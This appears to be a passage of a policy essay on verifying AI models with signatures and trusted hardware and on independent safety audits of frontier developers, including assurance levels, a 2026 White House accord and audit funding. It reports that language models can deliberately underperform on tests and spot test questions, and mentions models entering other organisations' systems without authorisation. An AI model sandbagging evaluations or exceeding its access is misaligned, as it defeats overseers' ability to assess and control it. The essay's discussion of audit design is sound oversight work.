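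The system people use may also differ from the one the auditor tested. Song lists ways a company could save money without customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or giving the model less time to reason. In Attestable Audits, the TEE that serves customers would detect a change of model because the hash would no longer match. Song's design also commits the company to the hidden instructions it gives the model.

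But a system can become dangerous without anyone changing the weights. Suppose the treasurer chooses a model with an excellent signed score for protecting personal data. She writes instructions for it, connects it to the membership list and lets it send email. The hash still matches, but nobody has tested whether a stranger can get this chatbot to email them members' addresses.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, so even a harmless adjustment means the test result no longer matches the model. This errs on the side of caution, but a developer that updates its model every week would have to pay for a new test each time or persuade customers that an old result still applies.

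A signature could cover more of the system. NVIDIA already uses OMS to sign folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. An auditor could similarly sign a result for one combination of weights, instructions and tools. That would suit a product thousands of people use in the same form, but not the treasurer's chatbot, which is the only one of its kind.

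The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently during a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research by van der Weij and others showing that language models can deliberately underperform. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score counts as a pass. A TEE can prove that the model gave certain answers, but not that those answers showed its full ability. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training the model on them, but the model might still detect from their style that they belong to a test.

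Signed replies are a partial remedy. If the model later gives somebody dangerous help, that person can show a regulator a signed statement that the tested model wrote the reply. But this exposes the failure only afterwards, and only if someone reports the reply, which a person who wanted the dangerous help is unlikely to do.

### Which levers could work

Signing at upload is the most promising way to support the claim about files, because it takes no work from developers. The code-sharing site GitHub shows how much that matters. It automatically signs changes that people make through its website, but people who upload changes from their own computers have to set up signing themselves. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on only 9.65% of the changes uploaded this way. If Hugging Face signed every upload, nearly all its new models would soon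 have signatures.

These signatures would show which account uploaded a model and whether anyone had altered it since. They would not reveal tampering between training and upload, so large developers should still sign their models at the end of training.

Signatures will do little until software checks them automatically. The program that loads a model is the nearest equivalent to the browser. NVIDIA's loading program already checks the files against their checksums, so checking the signature as well would be a modest addition. Such programs can't yet refuse all unsigned models, because nearly all models are unsigned. They could start by checking for signatures on models from publishers that sign all their models. An unsigned model in NVIDIA's name, for example, should trigger a warning.

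Badges and search rankings would probably be weaker. Many people took the browser's padlock as a sign that a shop was honest, and they may take a "Signed" badge to mean that a model is safe. In June 2026, Hugging Face added a search filter for models that fit a user's hardware (Hugging Face 2026). It could add a similar one for signed models, which would help people who already care about signatures. A ranking boost might reach more developers, but it would have to be stronger than Google's was for HTTPS, which would make search results worse.

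Cloud marketplaces and company purchasing departments have more power over developers that sell through or to them. A marketplace could require a signature before it lists a model, at almost no cost to the developer. A large customer could also ask for a signed score on a test it chooses, run with the same instructions and tools that its staff will use. That would close much of the gap between tested and deployed systems. But like the federal HTTPS order, it would cover only the organisations that insisted on it, and small customers like the chess club would have to rely on whatever tests others had demanded.

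Public logs are easy to extend to model signatures, and Sigstore already has one. A log of test results would be useful only if it included failures, which developers have a reason to leave out. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes tamper-proof records of a model's other details, but these can still be incomplete.

Distrusting a hardware maker whose security had failed would be difficult. If researchers found a serious flaw in the TEE of a widely used AI chip, every result signed by those chips would become doubtful at once. Websites can switch to another CA, but Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced, and a data centre may have thousands of them.

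## Independent audits of AI developers' safety

A signed test result covers one model and one test. Customers, insurers and governments also want to know whether the company behind the model protects it from theft, searches thoroughly for dangerous abilities, and follows its own safety rules when a release is running late. Someone independent has to examine the company to find out.

The audit report is an attestation, but the work behind it has little in common with a certificate authority's. Let's Encrypt's software checks within seconds whether a token is present. A safety auditor spends weeks or months testing models, reading internal documents and interviewing staff, then writes an opinion that no program could compute and that another competent auditor might disagree with. The company also keeps changing its models, so the opinion may be out of date soon after the auditor signs it.

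### What an audit would cover

The fullest plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It concerns "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies wanted audits. But they acknowledge that the cheaper kinds of audit can show little.

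Under the plan, auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The plan leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills, and most of it doesn't apply to models whose weights are public.

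The authors' main worry is that an auditor can be right about whatever they examined and still be wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the well-behaved public chatbot, while staff use a riskier model inside the company.
- The auditor tests a model with one set of filters and tools, and the company later loosens a filter or adds a tool.
- Each part is safe by itself, but the combination isn't. A criminal might split an attack into innocent-looking requests and send them from several accounts.
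- The public service is well defended, but the servers that store the weights are not. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards.

A test of one model can't rule these out, so Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

A complete examination would be expensive, and parts of it are impossible with current technology. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit report can tell how much the auditor had to take on trust.

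| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the models' internals; samples of logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff in many roles | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that differs from policy | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
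| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, training data and any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Determined deception, including fairly small secret runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

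The cost estimates are very uncertain. The levels measure an auditor's confidence, not a company's safety, so an AAL-3 auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, because the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, is meant to let countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, verify an agreement on AI.

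### An AAL-2 audit, step by step

Suppose a developer states that it never releases a model before its safety team has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks. Under the proposal, an AAL-2 audit of that claim might go like this:

1. The auditor and the company sign a contract that sets the scope and guarantees payment whatever the result.
2. The company provides the model with and without its safeguards, samples of its test logs, and its safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough.
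3. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, to see whether the results hold up and whether the company reported only the flattering ones.
4. The auditor tries to break the safeguards, and looks inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.
5. The auditor compares a statistical signature of the tested model with that of the model customers use.
6. The auditor reads release checklists and records of internal disputes, and asks staff in several departments how releases really happen.
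7. The company can correct factual errors in a draft. If it objects to a conclusion, the auditor records the objection and a reply.
8. The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

Software could do much of the testing, but the auditor would still have to use judgment. Suppose the auditor learns that the safety team asked for two more weeks, got three days, and approved the release anyway. The company has kept its promise as written, but whether it behaved safely depends on what the team still wanted to test and why it agreed to the release.

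### Practice at the end of 2025

Few outside assessments came close to this standard when Brundage and colleagues surveyed them in December 2025. Most assessors could only send a model questions and read its answers, as customers do. They usually tested a model once, around its release, and examined the company much less. Assessors worked under confidential contracts, and some companies didn't name the assessors they used.

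The survey counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted version and could say publicly whether the redactions in the published one were reasonable. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had also found problems that developers fixed before release. Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent about outside assessment than OpenAI and Anthropic, and the survey found no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

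Few specialists were available to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that there were a few hundred worldwide, with METR employing roughly 21–50 people and Apollo Research 15–20.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord fills two pages, one of them taken up by signatures. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of protection:

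- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

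Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards for judging the company's controls. If the work then takes as long as an AAL-2 audit, results are unlikely before the spring.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad. It may cover both an evaluator who spends three weeks testing a model through its public interface and an auditor who spends a year inside the company. Much will depend on the contracts and on how strict the companies' own minimum standards are.

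Nothing in the accord is legally binding. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In 2023, companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, some of which called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but could count only what the companies had disclosed. A low score could mean that a company had broken a commitment or had kept it without saying so. The new accord is more specific and has dates, which should at least make it obvious if a company hasn't hired an auditor.

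### European and state rules

According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from its code on labelling AI content, must have independent evaluators assess their models, including after release, if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while there are so few, but it also gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly.

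California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Brundage and colleagues find that existing rules set few requirements for the content of a company's safety policy, and suggest that legislators could add compulsory audits to the disclosure rules. In their comparison, the two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out harms such as emotional dependence. The EU code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour.

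A federal law might replace the state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed framework depends on certified assessors and test methods that do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws before building the assessment system, companies would be subject to neither in the meantime.

### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, as an example of the danger when auditors depend on a few large clients. Certificate authorities also pay for their own audits, and those audits missed most of the important failures.

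The AI Evaluator Forum, which assessment organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard that forbids tying payment to results. That helps, but an auditor still knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Other industries often limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its fees from each client, and it would need ten equal clients to get down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, though a firm could also take on other kinds of work.

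Assessors also depend on developers for access, even if a charity pays for the audit. An assessor who wants to see a developer's next model before release has a reason not to embarrass the developer over the current one.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, or a levy on the whole industry. They find little evidence on which would work best and recommend none of them yet. A levy is probably the quickest to arrange, since six companies could start one without waiting for anyone else. It would help only if the companies also stopped choosing their own auditors, because otherwise they could still choose lenient ones.

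Independence from the companies may not be enough either. Many people with the right expertise own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in a company they audit and let recent employees do only narrow technical work. Some assessors also face political objections, and an auditor that one political party distrusts can't reassure the whole public, however careful its work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI.

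### Who could penalise a missing audit

Browsers warned visitors about sites without certificates, which gave websites a reason to get one. There is no close equivalent of the browser between AI developers and their users, but several kinds of organisation could withhold something that developers want.

Insurers have the best motive to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, some have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and others have begun to sell special cover for it. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote that paper, has proposed a standard under which businesses could get better insurance terms for using audited models. Audits would also give insurers the data they need to set prices. But insurers are better at pricing ordinary accidents than unprecedented disasters. A policy might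 well cover a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund, but people most want auditors to help prevent catastrophes large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

Large customers have already had some influence over security. Some leading AI developers pay for conventional security audits, such as SOC 2 reports, presumably because business customers ask for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require safety audits before they buy AI for health care or defence. This would work only on companies that want the contracts, which may not include companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which is developing advanced AI without prioritising product sales.

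A cloud provider could refuse to run an unaudited model. Its records of how much computing a developer has rented could also help an auditor look for secret training runs, since they don't come from the developer. However, Google sells cloud computing, runs an app store and develops frontier models, so it would be judging its own products and its competitors'. An app store also reviews only finished apps, so it could miss a developer's riskiest model if the developer runs it on its own premises.

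Governments could make audits a condition of doing business, but the US federal government has preferred agreements. The legal news site Mondaq reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government access to some advanced models before release. The federal centre that assesses AI may also find it harder to look impartial. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there have been reporting informally to a White House office, though they are formally part of an independent division of the Commerce Department. If that office also wants good relations with the companies, outsiders will wonder whether a favourable assessment reflects the evidence.

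The chess club's treasurer has no such influence. If she connects a chatbot to the membership list, she depends on whatever audits an insurer or a government has demanded, probably with larger risks in mind.

### Cheaper audits and public ratings

Let's Encrypt made certificates free by automating the whole process. Shared tools could automate parts of an audit. A program can rerun standard tests on each new version of a model, and a tool called stampr-AI already checks for changes in the "fingerprint" of models that companies offer online. Standard contracts would save lawyers' time. Protected hardware could let auditors test a model without being able to copy it. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems.

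Automating tests can reduce the cost of an audit only so far, because auditors still have to exercise judgement. If testing accounted for half the cost of a $1 million audit and became free, the audit would still cost $500,000. By comparison, each name on a Let's Encrypt certificate cost about two cents a year. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs, but think auditors may spend the savings on more thorough tests as AI becomes more dangerous.

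For companies this large, a shortage of auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If an AAL-2 audit took 15 people six months, auditing all six signatories at once would take 90 people, more than METR and Apollo Research together employed at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues hope to train academic researchers and to combine specialist groups with large accounting and testing firms. That would add people quickly, but few of them would have examined a frontier developer before.

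Public ratings need far fewer people, because raters can work from published documents. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index already grade companies this way. A search engine or a marketplace for AI models could rank companies' products partly by such a grade, as Google did with HTTPS, but the grade would be a poor signal. Whether a page uses HTTPS can be checked directly, whereas a company could raise a grade based on documents by publishing better ones, without improving its safety.

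The federal HTTPS scoreboard is a more promising model than the search ranking. It worked on a limited group of agencies that cared how they compared with one another, and frontier developers are an even smaller group. A public table could list facts that are hard to embellish: who audited each company, when, at which level, with what access, and which of the auditor's recommendations remain open. The auditing proposal suggests a similar public tracker of each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions.

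### Expelling a bad auditor

Auditing firms have themselves asked for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in auditing and could gain from rules that favour established firms. But the fear of undercutting is reasonable, because website trust seals with weak checks spread much further than a stricter rival.

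Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. To reduce the risk of capture, several governments might appoint its board, and many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

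Until such a body exists, those who rely on audits could refuse to accept a particular firm's work. Mozilla, for example, stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after the WoSign affair. An insurer or a government purchasing office could do the same now, although the refusal would affect only the insurer's customers or the office's suppliers.

Safety auditors would need evidence that is harder to get than it was on the web. The researchers who exposed Symantec and eMudhra could examine certificates without anyone's permission. The evidence behind a safety audit is mostly confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model can help make a weapon would be dangerous. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from the public summary whether an audit was careful.

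The best check in the proposal is for the oversight body to give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. A firm that was repeatedly more lenient than everyone who repeated its work would stand out, though disagreement alone wouldn't prove that the first auditor was careless, because experts can differ. The check is expensive. Repeating one in ten audits would add about 10% to the total bill if each repeat cost as much as the original.

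Incidents can also expose bad auditors if the auditors' earlier conclusions are on record. According to Mascellino, in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents during testing. If an auditor had recently approved the controls involved, a public register would let anyone ask what the audit had covered and why it missed the problem. One incident would prove little about an auditor, but several among its clients would be a reason to inspect its work.

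### Certificates that software can revoke

Some people want safety assessments to work more like web certificates. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes signed, expiring certificates for particular uses of an AI system. The assessor describes the whole deployment, including the model, its data, the actions it can take, how people supervise it, how to shut it down and its purpose. The assessor then scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), effects on third parties, control and auditability.

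For high-risk uses, the system must reach a threshold on every score. Suppose a hospital wants AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the threshold is 70. The system scores 74 for risk, 78 for alignment, 80 for effects on third parties, 85 for control and 66 for auditability. (A high score for risk has to mean low risk, or the rule would make no sense.) The system fails because its auditability score is below 70, even though its average is 76.6. Where lives are at stake, the bottom of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a control score of 72, give or take 5, would fail because it could be as low as 67.

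If the answer is yes, the hospital gets a certificate with the permitted use, any conditions, an expiry date and a hash of the evidence. The issuer can revoke it after an accident or a change to the system. The hospital's computers, or its insurer's, could check the certificate automatically before the AI runs.

The scores are the weak point, because software can verify who signed a 78 for alignment and that 78 is more than 70, but not that the system deserved a 78. Saparning wants scores to come from standard tests and verifiable evidence, but Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit frontier developers against. Without such criteria, an exact score would still depend on the auditor's judgement but would hide that judgement from readers.

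Brundage and colleagues propose a more modest idea that makes better use of software. The auditor writes an ordinary opinion and lists the conditions on which it rests, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A program monitors those conditions and marks the opinion as under review when one of them changes. The program only has to check whether the opinion still applies, not whether it was right, and signed model files would make part of that check easy.

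Someone still has to decide which changes matter. If every small update suspended the audit opinion, the opinion would be under review most of the time and people would stop paying attention, as they did with warnings that appeared too often. If the company decided, it could approve a change that an auditor would have questioned. Revocation would also need a transition period. A hospital can't switch off a system mid-shift because an auditor has withdrawn an opinion, just as browsers couldn't reject all of Symantec's certificates overnight.

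### A few deep audits or a minimum mark for everyone

People who favour a few deep audits can point to the shortage of auditors. A team that spends a month on a quick check of a minor developer can't spend that month examining a developer whose models could do far more harm. Shallow audits can also mislead, because at AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says, and a company that hides a dangerous model could pass. The public would probably not notice the difference between levels, just as most people thought the padlock meant more than a secure connection.

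Supporters of a broad minimum reply that the worst risks may not be at the companies that volunteer for scrutiny. Careful companies would pay for deep audits, while careless ones would save the money and move faster. An accident at an unaudited company could also damage trust in the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged trust in nuclear power. Even AAL-1 audits are useful because they sometimes find dangerous abilities or missing safeguards that a company has overlooked, although they wouldn't catch a company that lied to its auditors.

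Another argument for the broad mark is that a missing mark means something only if most honest companies have one. The counterargument is that requiring audits faster than auditors can be trained will produce bad audits. American caller ID shows that a compulsory mark can become common without becoming reliable. Companies may also ask for legal protection in return for being audited. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit would leave nearly everyone worse off.

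The choice is less stark for AI developers than it would have been for websites, because there are far fewer developers. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost about $6 million. If five of the six published their results, everybody would notice the one that didn't, so a missing audit could be informative almost at once. It would show that the company was unwilling or slow, but not that its models were dangerous.

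Deep audits of the six should therefore come first. Smaller frontier developers could have AAL-1 audits as trained auditors become available. Those reports should state what the auditor tested, for how long and with what access, and should not come with a badge. The treasurer might learn less from a sentence about three weeks of testing than from a green tick, but the sentence would be less likely to lead her to trust the chatbot with the membership list.
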